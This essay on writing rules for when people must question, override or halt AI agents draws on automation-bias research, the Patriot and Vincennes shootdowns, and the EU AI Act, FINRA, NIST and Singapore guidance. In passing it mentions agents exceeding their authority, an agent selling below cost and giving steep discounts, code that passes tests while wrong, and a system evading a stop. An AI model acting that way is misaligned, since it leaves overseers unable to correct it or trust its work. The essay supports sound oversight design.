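# Writing rules for when people must question, override or halt an AI agent

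## What an override doctrine is and what it must settle

An override doctrine is an organisation's written rules on when people must question, override or halt an AI agent, together with the training that supports those rules. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as making payments, sending messages, deleting files or running code, rather than only giving advice. The developer builds the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it has to write the doctrine.

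People need such rules because an agent can be competent and unreliable at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found drinks that employees wanted and adjusted the stock to suit them. But it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money.

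*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a person's presence does not make oversight reliable, though putting a person in charge is the usual answer to this kind of risk. Much depends on what that person has to do.

In a hypothetical company, an agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day, or about one every 29 seconds over an eight-hour day. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and a delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details and instructs the bank to pay. One member of the accounts staff, the supervisor, has a screen that lists the payments. The company's whole policy is the sentence "A human supervises the agent."

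### Questioning, overriding and halting

Questioning an agent means checking its output or intended action against independent information before relying on it. For example, the supervisor questions a payment by calling the supplier, on a number from the company's own files, to ask whether the bank account on the invoice is theirs. Rereading the agent's explanation would not count, because the explanation comes from the agent.

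Overriding an agent means replacing one of its decisions or actions with a human one while the agent keeps running. For example, a supervisor changes a $40,000 payment to the $4,000 shown on the purchase order, and the agent moves on to the next invoice.

Halting means stopping the agent, or a class of its actions, until someone with authority allows it to restart. For example, a supervisor might stop all payments, or only payments to bank accounts that changed this week.

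A phone call takes a few minutes and an override affects one invoice, but a full halt delays hundreds of payments, nearly all of which are probably correct. A needless halt is a halt or hold on an action that turns out to have been right. Any doctrine that produces useful halts will also produce some needless ones.

An override doctrine must also settle how a person is involved when the agent acts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software security, sets out the usual terms. A person "in the loop" approves each action, one "on the loop" watches a stream of actions and may intervene, and one "out of the loop" gets a summary afterwards. An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for consent. If a supervisor steps away, payments that need her approval wait until she returns, while payments she only watches still go out.

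A gate on every invoice, however, would give the supervisor 29 seconds for each, with no breaks and no time for phone calls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow, and warns that this can last a long time before a failure exposes it. Gates also tend to disappear. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, people stop checking a system that is usually right, and organisations remove an approval step once it becomes a bottleneck. A company may therefore believe its supervisor is in the loop when in practice she is on the loop or out of it.

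### Doctrine, procedure, rules of engagement and training

The word "doctrine" comes from the military, where it has a narrower meaning than "the rules". The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines it as fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures and terms, and adds that it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". One of its principles is to direct every operation towards a clear, achievable goal. This guides a commander's thinking but leaves the decision to him. An equivalent principle for the invoice agent would be that when a payee's identity is in doubt, delay does less harm than a wrong payment.

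A procedure is a series of steps that soldiers complete in the same order whatever the circumstances, so it leaves nothing to judgement. The Army's example is the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation. In an accounts department, an equivalent might be the fixed steps for blocking a supplier's record. The Army calls most of its doctrine descriptive, but it allows no deviation from some parts, including the control measures that keep its forces from hitting each other.

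The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, gives the official definition of rules of engagement as directives from a competent military authority on the circumstances and limits within which forces will start or continue combat. A unit abroad for a training exercise, for instance, may have authority to use force only in self-defence. The US rules combine two defaults. Commanders generally need a senior authority's permission to use some weapons and tactics, but may generally use whatever else they have until someone restricts it. By extension, rules of engagement for an AI agent are the limits within which it may act, and a deployer can use both defaults. For example, the agent may pay any known supplier unless someone blocks that supplier, but may pay a new supplier only after someone approves it.

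Training teaches people to apply all this under pressure. In one exercise, for example, a supervisor might have ten minutes to find a forged invoice and block the payment. The U.S. Army lists its training publications separately from its doctrine, but an override doctrine includes both rules and training, because a rule that nobody has practised may fail the first time someone needs it.

These documents can also do harm. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared two US air defence systems, one of them the Patriot, whose missiles have hit friendly aircraft. They concluded that an organisation's doctrine and training can themselves lead people to rely too much on a machine.

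### Automation bias, and why good performance makes it worse

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, such as when a supervisor releases a duplicate payment because the agent marked it "matched". It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a supervisor approves a forged invoice because no warning appeared on the screen.

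Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both forms in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients, and hid one prescribing error in each case. In some cases the students had no software checking their work. In others the software warned them of the error. In the rest the software missed the error and flagged a safe drug.

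| | No software | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the real error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students could open a drug reference with one click, and the experimenters had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The correct alerts did help a great deal, so nobody proposes doing without such software. But when the software fails, people who rely on it do worse than people with no aid.

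Experts do somewhat better than these students. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These percentages therefore do not carry over directly to an accounts department, but the bias can affect accounting too. Kahn and colleagues count the UK Post Office scandal as automation bias, because 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement over a faulty accounting system, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

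A long run of correct operation weakens vigilance further, for several reasons that are easy to run together.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of aviation research, reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and that they get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to become complacent, meaning they check too seldom, when a system is highly reliable, and that researchers find this in both experts and novices.

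People also miss more targets when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that observers missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute such misses mainly to a shift in the threshold. Observers can still tell a target from a non-target about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before they report one. If one invoice in a hundred were bad, a 30% miss rate would let three through every day. This figure is only illustrative, because the studies used images rather than invoices, and in several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, the shift appeared only when observers got feedback on their accuracy. Someone approving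 invoices may get that feedback late or never.

Finally, operators lose skill as machines do more of the work, so they are less practised when they have to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it now also applies to people who oversee AI agents.

Direct evidence on agents is newer and more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and each met one clearly dangerous command among the routine approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that replaces most of these prompts, and the testers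 were not working on their own code, but these factors don't as easily explain the decline within sessions.

Supervisors are partly right to check a reliable system less often. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular AI users who said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or the system had been doing well. But supervisors also need to notice when checking less stops being safe, and the same researchers' experiment suggests they often do not. In it, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote subtly wrong code that still passed the available tests. Participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came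 directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

A supervisor's own sense that something is wrong is therefore a poor basis for a doctrine. She needs triggers, which are observable conditions that require or permit her to question, override or halt the agent, whether or not she feels uneasy.

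### Six questions about any stop

Triggers are one part of a larger problem. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice and that a button is only one part of it. Perez asks four questions about any stop. What can technically be stopped, where, how fast and with what side effects? Who may stop it? What evidence is enough? And whose knowledge counts, both in deciding to stop and in contesting the decision afterwards?

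His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The button stops the escalator, anyone present may press it, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. All four questions have plain answers, but the arrangement can still fail. In February 2026 a man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

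Every answer is harder with an agent, starting with the technical one. Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. A model that decides to pay an invoice only emits a request, which a program with access to the bank account carries out. People can therefore halt the agent by revoking the program's credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. The invoice company could stop a payment this way, provided somebody knows which credentials to revoke.

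A deployer must also decide how to carry out the halt and when the agent may restart. Stopping can itself do damage. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the very release the shutdown was meant to prevent. The aim is a safe state, in which neither the stopped system nor anything that depends on it does further harm. A restart condition specifies what someone must show, and to whom, before the agent may run again. Without one, a halt lasts until so many unpaid invoices pile up that someone feels pressure to end it.

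Suppose the supervisor notices that three suppliers' bank details changed overnight and that the agent has already paid all three. She suspects fraud, but the only rule she has is "A human supervises the agent."

| Question | What she needs to know at two o'clock |
|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | Whether she can block payments to changed accounts only, or must stop all payments, and whether the bank can recall the three that have gone. |
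| Who may stop it? | Whether she may do so herself or needs the finance director, who is in a meeting. |
| What evidence suffices? | Whether three changes in one night are enough, or she must first prove that one is false. |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Whether a supplier's word on the phone outweighs the agent's record that the details are valid. |
| How is the halt carried out? | What happens to payments in progress, which the ledger may show as paid when the bank has not sent them. |
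| When may the agent restart? | What she must check first, and who gives permission. |

The sentence doesn't settle any of the six questions. If she spends half an hour looking for the finance director, the agent pays about sixty more invoices in the meantime.

By contrast, a rule could read: "If two or more suppliers' bank details change within a day, any member of the accounts staff must block payments to the changed accounts in the bank portal, without asking first. Ask the bank to recall payments already sent, and mark unsent ones as unpaid in the ledger. The block stays until the treasurer has confirmed each account by phoning the supplier on a number already on file." This rule is not much longer, and it answers all six questions for one kind of trouble. The threshold of two is a guess. A company with thousands of suppliers might see two legitimate changes every morning, in which case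 the rule would require a needless block every day.

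## What the US Army changed after Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. The Army had written rules, trained crews and a person at the controls throughout. Between the two shootdowns, commanders also added a safeguard that should have given people another look before the system fired, but it did not prevent the second.

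Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory. The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry remain secret. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls warning the Army in 1992 against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, so he knows the system well but also has a stake in the argument.

### Who has to act before a missile fires

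Patriot's radar detects an object, and its software classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. In semi-automatic mode, the invoice agent would need approval for every payment, while in automatic mode it would send payments as the supervisor watched.

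Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s meant to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and a radar track is easier to misidentify. Hawley calls the software "brittle" in these conditions, meaning it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance instructing crews not to use automatic mode.

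In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the result, although the record was mixed. Hawley mentions reports of near misses on friendly aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes how a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Even so, Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

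*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." After 1991 the Army cut crews' training and put less experienced people in key positions. Units taught air battles as a routine to master, much as they taught setting up the equipment. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but crews' training never included this finding. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that an Army briefing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq found that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened.

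### The Tornado

In late March 2003, a Tornado jet was flying back from Iraq into Kuwait. Government Executive says the jet reportedly missed the zone that commanders had cleared for friendly aircraft, and that its identification beacon could not communicate with the air defence system. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew therefore appeared to be under attack, and its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. The missile killed both men in the Tornado.

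Ding notes that testers had already seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or told the crews. The crew also had little time to discover the fault themselves. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had under ten seconds, though the two figures may cover different periods.

The sources also differ on which mode was in use. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. They don't say which incidents, but the Tornado shootdown is more likely to be one of them than the F/A-18 shootdown, because Hawley's detailed account of the F/A-18 puts that battery in automatic mode. If so, the Tornado's crew died even though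 a person had to approve the shot. Hawley's broader conclusion that any automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic would still hold.

### The "second look" and the F/A-18

After a Patriot missile hit the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The radar and software kept selecting targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

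This arrangement gave the order to ready the launchers a different effect in each mode.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fire if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fire unless an operator stops them |

Hawley gives the sequence that led to the second shootdown, on 2 April:

1. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when several of them followed the same aircraft from nearby positions, according to Ding.
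2. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare to fire and had not yet decided to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. The first launcher to become ready fired at the false track.
5. Near its target, this type of missile switches on its own seeker and steers to hit whatever it finds. There was no ballistic missile to find, but the F/A-18 was close by. The missile hit it and killed the pilot.

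If the launchers had been ready while the battery was in automatic mode, it would probably have fired at the false track sooner. Standby failed as a safeguard because it blocked only the last step of an engagement. The software had already selected a target, so readying a launcher removed the only obstacle to a shot. The order did not require anyone to look at the track again.

Semi-automatic mode would have given the director what he wanted, but Hawley considers it too slow for ballistic missiles. The Army later found a better solution in a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) contains Hawley's description of the control, which he says has the same effect as standby without the drawback. With Weapon Safe on, readying a launcher should no longer be enough to fire it.

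US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by adding a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The F-16's pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, and nobody was hurt. The Patriot crew had reportedly left the system on automatic while taking cover. Two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because Patriot did not fire at the F-16. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between about 2% and about 52%, even if they were a random sample.

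### What the Army and the Air Force changed

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units. After a Patriot hit the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, so a battery needed specific permission for each shot. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can ask for permission to fire and get an answer, so in Hawley's view the Air Force had taken Patriot out of the fight with this rule. Patriot units fired no more missiles in the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. Nobody therefore found out whether the rule would have prevented another friendly-fire death, or how many people might have been killed by a missile that a battery had no permission to engage.

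The Army's lessons-learned centre recommended operating Patriot systems manually and making every effort to avoid autonomous firing units. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, then reviewed Patriot's performance. Kahn and colleagues report that it concluded a series of human and machine failures had combined to cause the shootdowns. It found the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission. It also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, and that training exercises had already exposed the problem. According to Ding, the board could not work out why nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

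The board recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement, and training crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

The Army acted on some of this. Before 2003, firing decisions were largely up to two people in a van. According to Hawley, the Army added a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the control room of a Navy cruiser, to the battalion command post. The centre would take over firing decisions only if it proved to give people a better picture of the air battle quickly enough. In a 2006 test of the new arrangement and updated software, friendly-fire incidents still occurred far too often. The test unit had not reached its training goals, so the result is weak evidence about whether the centre itself was a good idea.

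By 2017 the Army had added more oversight to the chain of people and equipment that leads to a shot. It had added incidents like those of 2003 to training, and instructors taught crews how to query the system to check its classifications. A crew can, for example, judge a track by its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. This evidence is better than the software's label but only partly independent of it, because most of the data reaches the crew through the same system. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot could be wrong.

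### What Hawley says the Army left undone

Hawley's overall verdict is much less favourable. The Army did not make training substantially longer, and most of its changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. The Army bought extra training equipment, but Hawley complains in his Armed Forces Journal article that it did not follow up on the teaching methods his team had recommended. He also quotes the Pentagon's chief weapons tester as saying that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

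Hawley also objects to how the Army treated the tactical director. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended that a general formally reprimand him for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts they knew they had fired at an F/A-18.

His objection is most convincing about the order, because the system turned an instruction to prepare into a shot. The failure to abort is harder to judge, since he does not describe the evidence the board relied on. But even if the director was partly at fault, a reprimand would have left the order just as dangerous for the next director.

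Hawley's broadest complaint is that for about 20 years US policy required automated air defence to operate under "positive human control", and nobody clearly defined the phrase. Officials could say they met the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because vigilance fades over long quiet stretches and a crew may then have only seconds to understand a complicated situation. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

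He still does not reject automation. He argues that people who insisted on managing each shot would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He wants crews to build trust through experience, one type of situation at a time.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does similar work at sea and can also fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues find that the Navy relied more on people and less on automation than the Army did. Several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Crews can also switch on automated functions separately, such as identifying tracks or firing at threats that meet set criteria, while Patriot's automatic mode came closer to switching everything on or off together.

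Navy training material warned sailors that the identification equipment might be faulty. But a 1991 manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. Even with the warning, the Navy needed a default for cases of doubt.

Three years earlier, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew had intelligence that an attack might come that weekend. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The official inquiry found that the Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

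According to Ding, human error is only part of the explanation. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. An engineer with combat experience had argued for a climb and descent indicator in the 1970s and lost. Some evidence also suggests that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, so a sailor who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

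A doctrine that favours human judgement can still fail when people misread the evidence, as happened on the Vincennes. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. There are too few cases, and their circumstances differ too much, to tell which service had the safer approach. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry risks.

### US policy since then

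The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on such weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role, which also distinguishes Patriot's two modes. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

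Some of the criticism of "positive human control" also applies to this phrase. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes it to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. That reading is more useful because it names things a person must be able to do, but it doesn't specify how much time and information the person needs.

In 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets.

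On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire, and asked how the new text would prevent it.

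The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 16 September, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that AI could shape a decision to strike while a person remained formally responsible for it. Oliverio's report on the hearing, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), still described the 2023 text as the requirement.

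One witness, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She questioned whether a person supervising several systems can spot a bad recommendation in time, and said that people often lack the information, time or ability to challenge one. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission. She gave an argument rather than measurements, but it fits what happened to the Tornado if a person did authorise that shot.

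### What a civilian deployer can take from this

Suppose the invoice company copied the standby rule. After a wrong payment, the treasurer cuts the agent's connection to the bank but lets the agent keep approving invoices, which collect in a queue. The next morning, a colleague worried about late fees asks IT to "get the bank connection ready". IT restores it, and the 400 queued payments go out at once, including any forged ones.

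A rule modelled on Weapon Safe would require a person to approve each payment: "While a hold is in force, the agent may prepare payments but may not send them. A member of the accounts staff must release each payment by name, after checking the bank account against the supplier's file." Restoring the connection would then not send any payments. Unlike the order to the launchers, the rule also specifies what the person must check.

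The company should test any new hold before relying on it. Commanders in Iraq had little chance to do so, with only days between the two shootdowns and a war under way. An accounts department can run the test in an afternoon by queuing test payments, putting the hold on, giving the order that lifts it and checking which payments go out. The people who would give that order should take part, because the tactical director was mistaken about what his own order would do.

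An agent should run without approval only on the kind of work where it has a good record. The Army could learn little from Patriot's success against Scuds about how the system would treat friendly aircraft. Similarly, an agent's clean record on repeat payments to old suppliers is weak evidence of how it will handle a supplier whose bank account changed yesterday. The deployer could let the agent make the repeat payments automatically and require approval when a supplier's account has changed, much as Navy crews could switch on some Aegis functions and leave others off.

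Supervisors also need to be told about known faults. If the company's testing shows that the agent sometimes accepts a forged letter announcing new bank details, the doctrine should describe the fault and what such a letter looks like. The screen should display the decisive fact plainly, such as "bank account changed yesterday", so that the supervisor doesn't have to compare two records the way sailors on the Vincennes had to compare altitudes.

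Anyone who passes a decision to a more senior person should write down what happens if that person does not answer in time. Under the Air Force's rule, a battery could not fire without permission, whatever was coming towards it. A similar default would be sensible for most invoices, with the payment waiting if the treasurer cannot be reached. For a payment that keeps a hospital's power on, the company might name a deputy who can approve it.

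The company's policy, "A human supervises the agent", is as vague as "positive human control". A usable version would include a line such as "The supervisor can see each payment to a changed account for at least one hour before it is sent, and can block it from her screen."

### Where the analogy fails

Delay does far less harm in most offices than under missile attack, where a Patriot crew that waits may die. Paying a supplier a day late, for example, usually causes only annoyance. A civilian deployer can therefore tolerate many more needless halts than the Army could, and should set its defaults to halt more readily. Some agents are exceptions, such as one that defends a network against an intruder and may also have only seconds to act.

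Patriot fired only 11 times in the campaign, so a commander could in principle examine every engagement. The supervisor cannot examine every invoice, but the company will soon have enough payments to measure how often the agent is wrong and whether a new rule helps, which is more evidence than the Army ever had from combat.

Patriot also did one narrow job, and its worst faults had already shown up in tests. An AI agent can read unfamiliar documents, use several tools and fail in ways nobody has listed. Its developer may also replace the underlying model, which makes earlier test results out of date. A deployer therefore has to retest more often and should not expect a list of known faults to be complete.

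The Army could also have its weapon changed, which is how it got Weapon Safe. A company that rents an agent from a developer may get only the settings the developer offers. If the product has a single switch for all payments, the company cannot set the agent to hold only payments to changed accounts. It would have to put that check somewhere it controls, such as the approval settings in its bank's portal.

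## What laws and published frameworks ask of organisations that deploy agents

In late 2026, companies that deploy AI agents have plenty of advice on supervising them but few binding rules. A European Union law requires that people be able to stop some AI systems, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Singapore's government and the World Economic Forum offer more practical guidance, but it is voluntary. None of these documents would clearly require the invoice company to replace the sentence "A human supervises the agent."

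### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, for example as a safety component, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk. Paying suppliers is not one of the eight areas, so the oversight rules would probably not cover the invoice agent. They would cover an agent that screens job applicants, because employment is one of the areas.

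Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults and decide not to use it. These people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A deployer that buys such a system should therefore receive the means to override and halt it, though the provider may leave some oversight measures for the deployer to put in place.

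The same article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since students in the prescribing experiment still relied on faulty alerts after being warned about them.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use, and must tell the provider and the public authority without undue delay.

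If a recruiter notices that a screening agent has rejected nearly every applicant over 50, her company may have to suspend the agent, because age discrimination affects a fundamental right. Article 26 does not specify how many rejections are enough, whether the recruiter may stop the agent before her manager agrees, or what the company must show before it uses the agent again. She must have "authority", but the company decides how much. The duty to suspend also does not cover every serious failure, such as a forged invoice that may cost a company a large sum without endangering anyone's health, safety or rights.

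Both articles were due to apply to the eight listed areas from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in those areas and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The EU's stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

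The amendment also weakened a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Article 4 originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough for their work. The European Union decided that this was too strict for some organisations, particularly small ones, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A European invoice company would therefore have to do something to teach its supervisor about the agent, but would not have to ensure that she reached a particular standard.

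Even after the new dates arrive, the Act may fit agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries when deployed, its risks stay fairly stable, and each organisation involved has a distinct role. A deployer can quickly break all three assumptions by connecting an agent to a tool that the agent's provider never tested. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the oversight provisions badly suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

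### US guidance from FINRA and NIST

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral, so firms must still comply with them when they use AI. Those rules already require firms to keep written supervisory procedures. A brokerage that uses an agent for regulated business therefore needs written procedures for supervising that business.

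FINRA gives firms little direction on what to write about agents. In FINRA's *GenAI*, it suggests that supervision may need to suit the type and scope of each agent, and offers four things to consider:

- how to monitor the agent's access to systems and its handling of data
- where to put a person in the loop
- how to track the agent's actions and decisions
- how to limit what it does

These four are useful headings for a doctrine, but a firm has to supply everything under them, including who should be able to stop an agent and on what evidence.

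FINRA returned to the subject on 27 January 2026. One risk listed in Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) is that an agent may exceed its intended scope and authority. The uses FINRA describes include agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades with varying human oversight. Separate US rules on automated trading matter more for those trading agents. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* invites firms to send feedback for future guidance, which may be more specific.

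In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI in general, rather than agents specifically. One provision says an organisation should have ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so. This ties the decision to stop a system to evidence of how it behaves. For example, an invoice agent that started emailing suppliers to negotiate discounts would be outside its intended use, even if the discounts were good. But an agent that pays a forged invoice is doing its intended job badly, and NIST sets no threshold for how badly an agent must perform before the organisation should stop it.

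Perez cites this provision and Article 14 when he complains that rules on stopping AI rarely specify who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, what to do if the system evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

### Singapore's framework

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced a framework specifically for AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA published a longer version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

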